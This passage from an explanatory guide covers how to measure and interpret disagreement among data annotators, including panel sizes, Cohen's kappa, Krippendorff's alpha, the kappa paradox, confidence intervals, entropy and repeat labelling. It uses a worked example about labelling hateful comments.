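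One annotator also can't represent a group. In this example, a younger annotator has a 40 percent chance of giving the answer that most younger users reject. Even panels with matching demographics aren't interchangeable. When Maurer and colleagues randomly split the 4,309 annotators of an international dataset into two halves with similar make-up, only about half of the effects they detected appeared in both.

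Maurer and colleagues point out that a representative pool doesn't guarantee a representative panel for each item. If a group makes up 10 percent of the pool and five people label each comment, about 59 percent of comments will have no annotator from that group. They suggest concentrating labels on items where annotators' background is likely to matter, for example by having many women of different backgrounds label comments that contain slurs against women. A team that does this should record it, because those labels no longer represent the judgments of the general population.

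Teams should also assign items at random within whatever groups they choose. In the hate speech data, Hindu annotators seemed to respond differently to texts full of slang, misspellings and foreign characters. The researchers found that these annotators had happened to receive more of these texts and tended to rate them as not hateful.

A team that wants to understand why its annotators differ may learn more by asking about their attitudes than about their demographics. *Accurate and Data-Efficient Toxicity Prediction when Annotators Disagree* (2024) reports that demographic data added little to predictions of people's toxicity ratings once their survey answers were available.

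### How many labels it takes to see a split

Suppose a large population is evenly divided on whether a comment is hateful, and the team picks its annotators at random. The chance that three annotators all choose "hateful" is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 percent. The chance that all three choose "not hateful" is the same, so a panel of three is unanimous 25 percent of the time. A panel of five is unanimous 6.25 percent of the time. In general, if a share *p* of the population holds one view and the rest hold the other, the chance that *n* annotators all agree is *p*ⁿ + (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

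| Division in the population | 3 annotators | 5 annotators | 10 annotators | 20 annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | 25% | 6.25% | 0.2% | under 0.01% |
| 70–30 | 37% | 17% | 2.8% | 0.08% |
| 90–10 | 73% | 59% | 35% | 12% |

If a dataset has 1,000 comments that divide people evenly and each gets three labels, about 250 will look uncontroversial because all three labels match. A common way to save money is to collect two labels and pay for a third only if they differ. This makes the problem worse, because two annotators agree on an evenly divisive comment half the time. Minority views are even harder to detect. A team needs 29 annotators to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one person who holds a view shared by a tenth of the population.

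The majority in a small panel can also differ from the majority in the population. If 60 percent of the population considers a comment hateful, a majority of five randomly chosen annotators will label it "not hateful" 32 percent of the time. Estimating the size of the split takes even more labels. The margin of error is about 22 percentage points with 20 annotators and about 10 with 100.

A larger panel will also produce more mistaken labels. If each of 20 annotators mislabels 5 percent of items by accident, about 64 percent of items will have at least one mistaken label, so a single dissenting label is weak evidence of a real minority view.

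All these figures assume that the annotators answer independently. People from the same social circle or training session may not, and language models used as annotators can be much less independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* found that a panel of nine model judges was worth about two independent ones because the models made similar errors.

Factual tasks need fewer labels per item, since the extra labels only have to cancel out mistakes. If each annotator is right 80 percent of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right 90 percent of the time, a majority of five 94 percent and a majority of seven 97 percent. *KαLOS finds Consensus* (2026), a paper on image labelling, describes a similar levelling-off in a cell-labelling project, where the quality of the pooled labels stopped improving at about six non-pathologists per image area. In the paper's own simulations,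 agreement scores rose little beyond six to eight annotators, and they fell when the annotators followed different labelling conventions.

### More items or more labels per item

A team that can collect 1,000 labels could get one label for each of 1,000 comments or 20 labels for each of 50. If the labels are for testing models, the team should choose the option that makes the result repeatable, so that another team with new comments and new annotators would reach the same conclusion about which of two models is better.

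According to *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025), the usual three to five labels per item come from research on training models rather than evaluating them. The researchers used simulation to look for a number better suited to evaluation. They fitted a statistical model to the label patterns in five real datasets, then used it to generate human labels, answers from a model A that responds exactly as the human population does, and answers from a model B with some random noise added. A reliable test should find A better. They varied the budget from 100 to 50,000 labels and the number of labels per item from 1 to 500.

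The best choice depended mainly on the metric used to score the models. Accuracy gives a model a point for an item if its most common answer matches the annotators' most common label. Total variation compares the full distributions of answers and labels. If 60 percent of annotators and 90 percent of a model's answers call a comment toxic, the shares differ by 0.3 for "toxic" and 0.3 for "not toxic", which gives a distance of 0.6.

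For accuracy, labeling more items usually worked better than collecting more labels per item. One simulation, based on a large set of social media comments rated for toxicity, used 2,500 labels in total. A beat B 86 percent of the time with one label for each of 2,500 comments. That share fell to 70 percent with five labels for each of 500 comments, and to 41 percent with 100 labels for each of 25. The noise in B's answers seldom changes which answer is most common, so taking the majority of many answers hides B's faults.

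For total variation, large panels usually did best, but moderate ones could be worse than none at all. In the same simulation, A won 86 percent of the time with one label per comment, 77 percent with ten and 87 percent with 250. (With a single label per item, total variation and accuracy rank the models identically.)

*Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) draws on this work to advise teams to add items if they only want to know whether a model matches the majority, and raters if they want to capture the range of opinion. Korn and Welty say that three to five raters per item are often too few, recommend more than ten in many cases, and find that about 1,000 labels in total can be enough.

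That last figure should be treated with caution. With 1,000 labels on the toxicity data, 120 per comment worked best for total variation, but that covers only about eight comments. The simulated model B was noisy on every kind of comment, whereas a real model may fail only on sarcasm or on one dialect, and eight comments could easily include neither. The researchers also had no budget to check their results by collecting new labels.

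Another weakness of the simulation was that it treated every label as if it came from a new person. In practice the same annotator labels many items, and a strict one is strict on all of them, so 1,000 labels from 20 people carry less information than 1,000 labels from 1,000 people. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) addressed this by repeatedly sampling from the real labels and, where the data allowed, keeping each annotator's labels together. The table gives the smallest budget that reliably separated the two models in each study, and the number of labels per item that worked best at that budget. In both studies, noise affected about 30 percent of model B's answers.

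| Data and scoring | Pandita and colleagues, 2025 | Pandita and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, majority label | 2,500 labels, 1 per item | 2,500 labels, 1 per item |
| Toxicity, label distribution | 1,000 labels, 120 per item | 1,000 labels, 20 per item |
| DICES, majority label | 1,000 labels, 1 per item | 5,000 labels, 40 per item |
| DICES, label distribution | 500 labels, 80 per item | 1,000 labels, 100 per item |
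| D3code, majority label | 2,500 labels, 2 per item | 10,000 labels, 100 per item |
| D3code, label distribution | 1,000 labels, 140 per item | 1,000 labels, 100 per item |

For the 2026 figures on D3code, a set of comments rated for offensiveness by people in 21 countries, the researchers did not keep annotators' labels together. The advice to use many labels per item when comparing distributions held up in all three datasets, but the advice to use one or two for majority labels held up only on the toxicity data. When the difference between the models was smaller, even 50,000 labels were not enough to separate them by accuracy on DICES if the researchers kept annotators' labels together, while 2,500 were enough when they compared distributions.

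A team whose data resemble none of these can run a pilot instead. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability* describes the textbook method, which is to estimate how much of the variation in scores comes from items, raters and other sources, and then calculate how many items and raters would reach a chosen level of reliability. The pilot should have many annotators per item, even if the final dataset won't. Most comments in the toxicity data had only about five labels, and when Pandita and colleagues reduced DICES to five raters, its results resembled those for toxicity. One label per item may therefore have seemed to work for toxicity partly because so few people had labelled each comment.

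## Measuring agreement and reading the result

Suppose two annotators, Anna and Ben, separately label 100 comments that users of the website reported. Both mark the same 20 as hateful and the same 60 as not hateful. Anna alone marks another 5 as hateful, and Ben alone marks another 15. Their raw agreement, the share of comments they gave the same label, is 80 percent.

Raw agreement is easy to understand but hard to compare between projects, because annotators would sometimes agree even without reading the comments. Two people choosing labels at random will agree half the time with two equally likely labels and a third of the time with three. Chance agreement is higher if one label is much more common than the others. In *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, Artstein and Poesio (2008) give the example of two people who label at random but both use the same label 95 percent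 of the time, and so agree on 90.5 percent of items.

### Kappa and alpha

Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that chance would produce and divides the remainder by the most that annotators could achieve beyond chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Anna marked 25 percent of the comments as hateful and Ben marked 35 percent. If their labels had nothing to do with the comments, they would both choose "hateful" for 8.75 percent of them (0.25 × 0.35) and "not hateful" for 48.75 percent (0.75 × 0.65), so expected agreement is 57.5 percent. Their observed agreement is 80 percent, which gives a kappa of (0.80 − 0.575) / (1 − 0.575), or 0.53. Kappa is negative when annotators agree less often than expected by chance.

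Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives its general form:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

For labels without an order, observed disagreement is the share of pairs of labels for the same item that differ, which is 20 percent here. Expected disagreement is the probability that two labels drawn at random, without replacement, from all 200 differ. With 60 "hateful" and 140 "not hateful" labels, that is 2 × 60 × 140 / (200 × 199), or 42.2 percent. Alpha is 1 − 0.20/0.422, which is also 0.53.

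The two coefficients can give different results because kappa uses each annotator's own label frequencies, while alpha pools them. Suppose Anna and Ben agree on 60 comments, 30 as hateful and 30 as not hateful, and disagree on 40. If each labels 20 of the disputed comments hateful, kappa and alpha are both 0.20. If Ben labels all 40 hateful, he is applying a looser standard than Anna. Alpha stays at 0.20, but kappa rises to 0.31 because annotators with such different label frequencies would agree less often by chance.

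Hayes and Krippendorff consider this a serious defect, because a systematic difference between annotators is evidence that another team could not repeat the labelling. Artstein and Poesio agree that alpha is better for judging repeatability, but they think kappa captures something else useful. They compare the annotators to two stock analysts, an optimist who usually says "buy" and a pessimist who usually says "sell". The two seldom agree, but when they do, their advice deserves more trust than the same advice from two optimists. In practice, the choice between alpha and kappa usually matters little, and even less as the number of annotators grows.

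### Choosing a measure

Cohen's kappa is for exactly two annotators who have both labelled every item. Fleiss' kappa allows more, and measures agreement on an item as the share of annotator pairs that agree. If five annotators split 3 to 2, the majority contains three agreeing pairs and the minority one, so 4 of the 10 pairs agree. Unlike Cohen's kappa, Fleiss' kappa pools all annotators' label frequencies, as alpha does. It also requires the same number of labels for every item, as James (2026) notes in *Counting on Consensus*.

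Alpha works with any number of annotators and with missing labels, so it is convenient for crowdsourced data, in which few annotators label every item. Items with only one label are left out of the calculation.

Alpha can also account for how far apart two labels are. In Hayes and Krippendorff's example, five people rated election coverage in 40 articles on a four-step scale, supplying 159 of a possible 200 ratings. Alpha is 0.48 if every mismatch counts equally, but rises to 0.76 if it treats the scale as ordered, because most of the disagreements were only one step apart. The lower figure is appropriate if the exact step matters, and the higher one if a disagreement between "competitive" and "likely winner" is minor.

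| Data | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| Two annotators, unordered labels, none missing | Cohen's kappa |
| Two annotators, ordered labels, none missing | Weighted kappa, which gives credit for near misses |
| Three or more annotators, unordered labels, the same number for each item | Fleiss' kappa |
| Two or more annotators, ordered or unordered labels, some missing | Krippendorff's alpha |
| Scores on a continuous scale | Alpha, or an intraclass correlation, which compares differences between items with differences between raters |
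| Highlighted passages | F1, which measures how many of the same passages two annotators marked |

Ordinary correlation is not a substitute for a measure of agreement. If one rater always scores answers 20 points higher than another, their scores correlate perfectly even though the two raters never give the same score.

Alpha is also easier to misread because teams can define distance themselves. Artstein and Poesio asked people to mark the stretch of a dialogue that a later expression referred back to. Alpha was above 0.99 when they measured each stretch by its position in the whole dialogue, but below 0.17 when they measured the same annotations by their distance from the later expression. People nearly always marked something close to the expression, so their choices looked almost identical on the scale of a whole dialogue but quite different on the scale of a few sentences. An alpha for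 anything more complicated than plain labels therefore means little unless the team reports how it measured distance.

### Rare labels

Suppose Anna and Ben next label 100 comments drawn at random from the site, where hateful comments are less common than among the reported ones.

| | Reported comments | Random comments |
|---|---|---|
| Both say hateful | 20 | 2 |
| Both say not hateful | 60 | 90 |
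| Only Anna says hateful | 5 | 4 |
| Only Ben says hateful | 15 | 4 |
| Raw agreement | 80% | 92% |
| Expected agreement | 57.5% | 88.7% |
| Kappa | 0.53 | 0.29 |

Raw agreement is higher on the random comments, but kappa is much lower. Each annotator now says "not hateful" 94 percent of the time, so chance alone would produce 0.94 × 0.94 + 0.06 × 0.06, or 88.7 percent agreement. Agreement could exceed that by at most about 11 percentage points, and Anna and Ben's exceeded it by only about 3. Alpha falls to 0.29 as well. Researchers call this combination of high agreement and low kappa the kappa paradox, and it also appeared in a 2026 replication of political science codings.

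Artstein and Poesio defend the low kappa. Agreement is supposed to show that annotators can tell the labels apart, but when nearly everything has the same label, people can agree without telling anything apart. If Anna had marked all 100 random comments "not hateful" without reading them, she would have agreed with Ben on 94, more than when she read them, but kappa would have been 0. Artstein and Poesio also show that when one label is rare, kappa roughly equals the share of one annotator's rare labels that the other confirms. Ben confirmed 2 of Anna's 6 "hateful" labels, or 0.33, close to the kappa of 0.29.

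Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities*, object that chance-corrected coefficients treat annotators as if they guessed deliberately and as often as possible. Real annotators, they say, guess reluctantly and only when an item is hard, so the correction for chance should depend on how difficult the items are rather than on how common each label is.

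To test this, they had more than 300 people judge the lengths of bars on a screen, a task with known answers. The two longest bars differed by one to eight pixels, and the researchers assumed that people who couldn't see the difference would guess between those two. Two people who were both guessing would then agree on the wrong bar as often as on the right one, so the researchers estimated agreement due to guessing by doubling the rate of agreement on the wrong bar. They subtracted this estimate from raw agreement to get what they called true reliability, then compared the result with seven measures across 384 sets of 100 paired judgements.

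Raw agreement predicted true reliability best, accounting for 84 percent of its variation, compared with 31 percent for kappa and alpha. Raw agreement overestimated it by 13 points on average, but kappa and alpha underestimated it by more than 31 points. When 99 percent of the items in a set had the same answer, kappa averaged 0.04, while true reliability averaged 0.56.

These results show that kappa is a poor estimate of how often people agree without guessing, but not that it is a poor measure of how well they find rare items. True reliability in this experiment is an average over all items, and nearly all of them had the common answer. The researchers also assembled the sets from judgements already collected, so the raters may never have faced the long run of identical answers that can lead an annotator to stop looking.

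Suppose two annotators each label 90 percent of hateful comments and 90 percent of harmless ones correctly, and make their mistakes independently. They will agree 82 percent of the time whatever the mix of comments. But kappa is 0.64 if half the comments are hateful and 0.25 if 5 percent are, although the annotators are equally skilled in both cases. Critics of kappa are therefore right that a low value need not mean bad annotators. Still, the low value reflects a real problem for a team that wants to collect examples of hate, because when 5 percent of comments are hateful, only 32 percent of those that either annotator marks as hateful really are.

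Some researchers prefer Gwet's AC1, which is less affected by rare labels. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (2017) found that AC1 stayed close to raw agreement while kappa dropped as one label came to dominate. AC1 is 0.91 for the random comments, but it would have been 0.94 if Anna had marked everything "not hateful" without reading it, so it would not have revealed the problem. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* (2025) also warns against applying the usual verbal labels for kappa to AC1.

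With two annotators and two labels, it is best to publish the four counts. Readers can then calculate any of these measures and see that Anna and Ben hardly ever agree about what is hateful. When there are more labels, *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2025) recommends also checking kappa for each label separately, since a good overall figure can hide one label that nobody applies consistently.

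### Where the thresholds come from

The most familiar scale for kappa comes from Landis and Koch (1977), *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*. They called values up to 0.20 slight, up to 0.40 fair, up to 0.60 moderate, up to 0.80 substantial and anything higher almost perfect. They needed names for the results of one example, in which a neurologist in Winnipeg and another in New Orleans sorted the same patients by how likely they were to have multiple sclerosis. The neurologists agreed on the category for 43 percent of the Winnipeg patients and 48 percent of the New Orleans patients, which gives kappas of about 0.21 and 0.30. Landis and Koch described their divisions as "clearly arbitrary" and offered no evidence that "fair" agreement was good enough for any purpose.

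The statistician Douglas Altman later changed some of the names in Landis and Koch's scale, calling the lowest band poor instead of slight and the second highest good instead of substantial. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, a teaching page from the University of York, presents both versions and favors Altman's, but adds that what counts as good agreement depends on what the assessment is for.

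Researchers in language technology mostly use stricter cut-offs, which Krippendorff proposed for content analysis in 1980. Data with an alpha of at least 0.80 count as reliable, and data between 0.667 and 0.80 support only tentative conclusions. Reidsma and Carletta (2008) explain in *Reliability Measurement without Limits* that Krippendorff chose 0.80 because he had observed that correlations between two hand-coded variables tended not to be statistically significant when reliability was lower. Carletta introduced the cut-offs to language technology in 1996, and researchers there applied them to kappa as well as alpha, and to data they did not intend to use for correlations.

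According to Artstein and Poesio, Krippendorff was very cautious about the lower limit and later called even 0.80 "a pretty low standard". In their experience, Artstein and Poesio found that only values above 0.80 ensured labels of reasonable quality, but they knew of useful collections with values of about 0.70. They argued against making any cut-off a condition of publication.

The thresholds for interpreting agreement scores are conventions, and they conflict. A kappa of 0.65 is "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale but too low even for tentative conclusions on Krippendorff's. A sensible threshold depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A researcher who wants a rough picture of online abuse can accept more inconsistency than a platform that suspends people's accounts.

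### Confidence intervals

Before comparing a coefficient with a threshold, a team should check how precise it is. A different 100 comments would have given a different kappa, and a confidence interval shows how much it might vary. The 95 percent interval is about 0.35 to 0.71 for the reported comments and −0.07 to 0.65 for the random ones. The random comments' kappa of 0.29 is therefore compatible with both no agreement beyond chance and "substantial" agreement. Only ten of these comments received a "hateful" label from anyone, and kappa depends almost entirely on how those ten were labelled. If Anna and Ben had agreed that two of the eight disputed comments were hateful, kappa would have been 0.54.

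Because of the overlap, the team also can't conclude from these data that Anna and Ben agreed less on the random comments. To find out, the team would need more comments that at least one of them considers hateful.

A common way to get an interval is bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing a new sample from the existing data, allowing repeats, and recalculating the coefficient each time. The middle 95 percent of the results form the interval. Hayes and Krippendorff did this 10,000 times for the election articles and got an interval of 0.71 to 0.81 around their alpha of 0.76. They also estimated the chance that the true alpha fell below a chosen standard, which was about 1 percent for a standard of 0.70 and about 95 percent for 0.80.

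They consider this more useful than the usual significance test, which only checks whether agreement is better than chance. Nearly any pair of people who read the comments will pass that test. Gwet shows in *Large-sample variance of Fleiss generalized kappa* that a formula built into SPSS and other statistical packages is not valid for confidence intervals.

Resampling comments doesn't show how agreement would change with different annotators. The interval of 0.35 to 0.71 applies to Anna and Ben, and another pair's agreement might fall well outside it.

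### Why no threshold guarantees usable data

A high coefficient with a narrow interval still doesn't make labels safe to train on. Reidsma and Carletta showed this with simulated data, so they knew the correct label for every item. Each of their 3,000 items had one feature that partly predicted which of five labels was correct. To imitate a human annotator, they made 200 damaged versions of the labels, with kappas from 0 to 1. In some versions the simulated annotator made random mistakes, and in others it used the least common label too often. They trained a small neural network on 2,000 of the damaged labels and tested it on the other 1,000 items twice, first against the damaged labels, as a real project would, and then against the correct ones.

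Random labeling mistakes did little harm, even when kappa was very low, because they contained no pattern for the network to learn. The network was also more accurate than its score suggested, because the test used damaged labels and sometimes counted correct answers as wrong.

Overuse of one label had the opposite effect. The network learned to overuse the same label, and since the test labels had the same fault, repeating the annotator's mistakes counted as correct. Below a certain kappa, the network's measured accuracy was higher than its real accuracy. When the feature predicted the labels very strongly, this happened only below about 0.55. With a moderate or strong predictor, it happened at kappas between 0.67 and 0.80, which many researchers accept, and with a weak predictor it could happen even above 0.80.

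The exact turning points apply only to this simulation, which had one feature and one kind of regular mistake. But a learner will pick up any regular mistake it can predict from its input, and the size of the coefficient can't be used to tell whether the mistakes are regular. Artstein and Poesio accept the result but add that the purpose of agreement is not to make labels easy to learn from. A network can learn a pattern unrelated to what the labels were meant to capture.

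Reidsma and Carletta therefore recommend looking at the disputed items separately. If the disagreements are random, one annotator's label on those items should not predict the other's. An association between them is a warning sign that the disagreements are not random, although a small sample may not reveal one. This test doesn't work with only two labels, because the annotators' labels on a disputed comment are then always opposites. The team can instead check which way the disputes go. On the reported comments, Ben chose "hateful" in 15 of the 20 disputes. Twenty coin tosses would give a split at least that uneven only about 4 percent of the time, so Ben probably calls comments hateful more readily than Anna does. On the random comments, the disputes split 4 to 4. The evidence of patterned disagreement is therefore stronger for the reported comments, even though they have the higher kappa.

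### Agreement and correctness

Suppose 10 of 100 comments contain a number that neo-Nazis use as a code, and neither Anna nor Ben recognises it, so both mark these 10 "not hateful". They also agree on the other 90, correctly marking 20 as hateful. Raw agreement is 100 percent, and kappa and alpha are both 1, yet Anna and Ben have missed a third of the hateful comments. Additional annotators who don't know the code would agree with them, and the confidence interval would not widen.

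In *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, Krippendorff distinguishes stability, replicability and accuracy, which people often confuse. Stability, or intra-annotator agreement, is whether one annotator would give the same labels again. Replicability is whether other annotators with the same instructions would give those labels. Accuracy is whether the labels match a trusted standard. Kappa and alpha computed between annotators measure replicability, which researchers settle for because they rarely have a trusted standard.

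Researchers have often claimed more than this. Craggs and McGee Wood (2005) found kappa used to assess "labelling accuracy" in one set of guidelines, and reliability connected with the objectivity of decisions in another paper. To check whether labels are accurate, a team needs evidence from outside the group of annotators. It could ask someone who tracks extremist slang to check a sample, including comments everyone agreed on. The team also needs outside evidence when it compares an automated grader with people, since both may have missed the slang.

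A coefficient may not measure replicability if the annotators influenced each other. Krippendorff warns that agreement rises when a team recruits close acquaintances, trains people without recording what it told them, or lets them discuss difficult items and settle on an answer. Discussion may well improve the labels, but another team that had only the written guidelines would probably get a lower coefficient. A project should therefore calculate agreement from the labels people chose before they discussed them.

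### Finding the disputed items

A single coefficient also doesn't show which items annotators disagreed on. Suppose five annotators label 90 comments and split 4 to 1 on every comment. Another five label a different 90, agree completely on 30 and split 3 to 2 on the other 60. In both cases 60 percent of pairs agree, and if each group uses the two labels equally often, Fleiss' kappa is 0.20 for both. The first group might include a few careless annotators, while the second group's labels identify 60 comments that someone should read.

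To find such comments, the team can score each item, most commonly by entropy, which measures how unpredictable a label is. If *p* is the share of annotators who chose a label, entropy in bits is the sum of −*p* × log₂ *p* over all the labels that anyone chose.

| Split among five annotators | Agreeing pairs | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 100% | 0 bits |
| 4 to 1 | 60% | 0.72 bits |
| 3 to 2 | 40% | 0.97 bits |

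The entropy of the 4-to-1 split is −0.8 × log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 × log₂ 0.2 = 0.26 + 0.46 = 0.72 bits. With two labels, the maximum is 1 bit, for an even split. James recommends reporting a measure of spread such as entropy alongside the agreement coefficient. The team can also sort the comments by entropy and read the highest-entropy ones first.

Entropy from a small panel is only a rough guide to the wider population. If people are evenly divided between two labels for a comment, the true entropy is 1 bit, but panels of five will average 0.83. For the same reason, entropies from panels of three and ten are not directly comparable. Entropy also ignores the order of a scale. Ratings of 1, 1 and 2 have the same entropy as ratings of 1, 1 and 5, so the standard deviation is more informative for numerical ratings.

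The team can use high entropy scores to choose which comments to read, but not to determine why the annotators disagreed. A 3-to-2 split has an entropy of 0.97 bits whatever caused it.

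## Finding out why annotators disagree

To find out why annotators disagree, a team has to collect more than their labels. It can ask the same people again, ask for their reasons, show them more context, recruit more annotators, or check whether the same people repeatedly disagree with each other. Each test detects some causes better than others.

| Possible cause | Useful test | Result that points to this cause |
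|---|---|---|
| Slips and inattention | Show the annotator the same item again some weeks later | The annotator changes the label and can't explain the old one |
| Differences in skill | Mix in items with known answers | Some annotators get many more of these wrong than others do |
| An ambiguous or incomplete item | Ask for reasons, or supply the missing context | The reasons rest on different readings, or the labels converge once everyone has the context |
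| Unclear instructions | Ask which rule each annotator applied | Annotators read the item alike but applied different rules |
| Different values | Ask again, with reasons and full context | Annotators keep their labels, and the same people take the same side on similar items |

One item can have several of these problems. Xu and Jurgens sort the causes of disagreement into features of the data, the task and the annotators, and point out that these features affect each other. For example, vague instructions can make individual annotators less consistent, and people from different social backgrounds may read an ambiguous text differently. Tiredness and the order of the items also shift people's answers.

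### Asking more people

Much of the evidence on these tests comes from natural language inference, a task in which annotators read two sentences and decide what the first implies about the second. If the first is "A woman is on a beach with her feet in the water," the statement that she is outside follows from it (entailment), the statement that she is in her living room conflicts with it (contradiction), and the statement that she has brown hair may or may not be true (neutral). Many pairs are less clear than these, and builders of recent datasets have mostly given annotators little instruction because they want models to draw the inferences that ordinary readers draw.

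Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested whether disagreement about such pairs is just noise. They took 100 pairs from each of five collections and showed each pair to 50 crowdworkers, who used a slider to rate how likely the second sentence was to be true. After they removed unusable ratings and workers whose answers had little relation to other workers' answers, 496 pairs remained, with an average of 39 ratings each.

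Ratings of a pair should form one cluster, perhaps a wide one, if people understand the pair in the same way and differ only through noise, and two clusters if they understand it in two ways. For each pair, the researchers set aside ten ratings and fitted two models to the rest, one with a single cluster and one that allowed several. They then checked which model better predicted the ten ratings. Most pairs had a single cluster, but in 20 percent a second cluster had a weight of more than a fifth. Where the models differed, the extra clusters usually improved the predictions. For one of the divided pairs, the ratings depended on whether swatting something means hitting it with force.

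This test separates random disagreement from disagreement that would recur with new raters from the same pool, but it can't show that both clusters are valid. If a third of the raters misread the instructions in the same way, they would form a cluster too. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) describes an inference task on which annotators disagreed although typically only one label was correct. The paper attributes the disagreement to the difficulty of imagining a different scenario. An annotator who can't think of another situation that fits the first sentence will believe that the second one follows, and keeping that label would leave an error in the dataset.

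Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) used even larger panels in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*. Their dataset, ChaosNLI, includes 100 new labels for each of 3,113 sentence pairs on which only three of the five original annotators had agreed. The new majority label differed from the old one on 25 percent of the pairs from the SNLI collection and 32 percent of those from MNLI.

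Two of these pairs had the same original vote, 3 to 2 for entailment over neutral. In one, a person is gliding with a huge parachute, and annotators judged whether that person is "falling to safety". The 100 new labels split 50 to 50. In the other, a woman on a bench is wearing headphones, and annotators judged whether she is listening to music. Of the 100 new annotators, 93 chose neutral and 7 chose entailment. The two pairs had the same entropy with five labels, but with 100 labels the entropy was 1 bit for the parachute pair and 0.37 bits for the headphones pair.

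The project's quality checks help to interpret those 7 labels. Before they could start, workers had to label five easy pairs correctly, and about 40 percent failed. The rest had to keep their accuracy above 75 percent on easy pairs hidden among the real ones. Those who remained got about 92 percent of the easy pairs right, so roughly 8 labels in 100 will be wrong even when the answer is obvious, and 7 votes for entailment are no evidence of a real minority view. Errors at that rate can't produce a 50–50 split, though.

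### Asking the same person again

If an annotator labels an item differently the second time, the first label did not record a settled opinion. Few projects check for this. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language technology and found only 56 that reported intra-annotator agreement. Over a quarter of the 56 didn't make clear how much time passed before annotators labelled the items again. In most of the others, annotators did so in the same session, when they may have remembered their answers.

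In their own experiment, 16 American crowdworkers labelled 50 items for each of four tasks and labelled them again two weeks later.

| Task | Agreement between two annotators | Agreement of one annotator with their earlier label |
|---|---|---|
| Is the tweet offensive? | 68.3% | 74.4% |
| Is the text positive, negative or objective? | 63.6% | 69.2% |
| Natural language inference | 58.6% | 72.6% |
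| Does the expression refer to something? | 76.2% | 80.5% |
| All four | 66.7% | 74.2% |

People therefore contradicted themselves on about a quarter of the items. Even the most consistent of the 16 people repeated only 81.5 percent of their labels, so a few careless workers can't explain this. But the researchers had picked items on which earlier annotators disagreed, so the rate for ordinary items is probably lower.

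The two columns show that two labels for the same item differed 33.3 percent of the time when they came from different people and 25.8 percent of the time when they came from the same person. If people disagreed only because each had a firm view, the second figure would be zero. If they had no stable differences, the two figures would be the same. About three-quarters of the disagreement between people was therefore no more than each person's own inconsistency.

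The pattern of stable differences between people would also surprise most researchers. The gap between the columns is 14 points for natural language inference, which people tend to regard as objective, and only 6 points for offensive language. These gaps are imprecise because each task had 50 items, but they are a reason not to assume that a split over an offensive tweet reflects firmly held values.

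An annotator may change a label because of a slip, because they were undecided both times, or because they reconsidered. Repeating some easy items as well can help identify the cause. Someone who changes those labels is probably not paying attention, while someone who changes only the difficult ones may be working carefully on borderline cases. Consistent labels can still be wrong, since an annotator who has misunderstood a rule will misapply it again in two weeks.

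Abercrombie and colleagues hoped to identify why people disagree on an item by combining the two kinds of agreement. Items on which people disagree with each other but not with themselves would be subjective, and items on which they also disagree with themselves would be ambiguous or difficult. To check this, two researchers with doctorates read the items and marked each as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. They often disagreed, with a kappa of 0.47 for natural language inference, 0.26 for offensive language, 0.11 for sentiment and 0.02 for the reference task. Even after they resolved their differences through discussion, their categories had no significant relation to either kind of agreement.

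That result doesn't refute the scheme, because the experts' categories may have been at fault. But it shows that even trained readers can tell little about the cause of a disagreement from the item alone, and it casts some doubt on the causes that Sandri and colleagues' linguist assigned to disputed tweets in the same way.

Unclear categories can make even an expert inconsistent. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one reader divided three Sumerian myths into episodes and gave each episode one of seven functions, such as "contact" or "disruption". The reader then repeated the task twice, with gaps of between five weeks and ten months. The boundaries were in similar places each time, with kappas from 0.47 to 0.73, but kappas for the functions were only 0.17 to 0.29. The reader had invented the categories and so was familiar with them. But the categories had names and no definitions,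 and the same function often began one step earlier or later in the next attempt. A study of one reader can't establish how common this is, but it gives a reason not to assume that inconsistency is carelessness.

Self-consistency may still help identify poor work when honest annotators differ, which agreement between annotators can't do. In *ARTICLE*, Dutta, Pandita and colleagues propose using a language model to estimate each annotator's self-consistency, so that people aren't penalised for holding a coherent minority view.

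### Asking for reasons

Annotators can explain their labels better than an outsider can guess the reasons, provided they explain each label when they choose it. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) collected such explanations for 122 inference pairs from ChaosNLI. The annotators' reasons differed noticeably from those linguists had proposed for such disagreements. Annotators often disagreed because they were judging different parts of what the text said, so they were in effect answering different questions.

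Annotators could also disagree about the comment "These people should all go back where they came from" because they are answering different questions. One may consider whether it attacks a group, and another whether its author means to threaten anyone. Both could answer their own question correctly. If the team learns this from their reasons, it knows it must say which question it wants answered.

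Reasons can also expose an ambiguity that a label hides. In one pair, an avenue extends less than three blocks to the sea, and the second sentence is "The sea isn't even three blocks away." An annotator gave this pair two labels, one in case the second sentence meant that the sea was nearer than three blocks and the other in case it meant farther. A project that allowed only one label and no comment would have recorded a label for only one of these readings.

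Agreement can be misleading too. In about 13 percent of the 122 pairs, annotators chose the same label but understood the text differently. For example, two people might both mark the website comment "hateful", one because it is hostile to immigrants and the other because they read it as a threat. If the team then changed its policy to cover only threats, the two would no longer agree.

### Adding context

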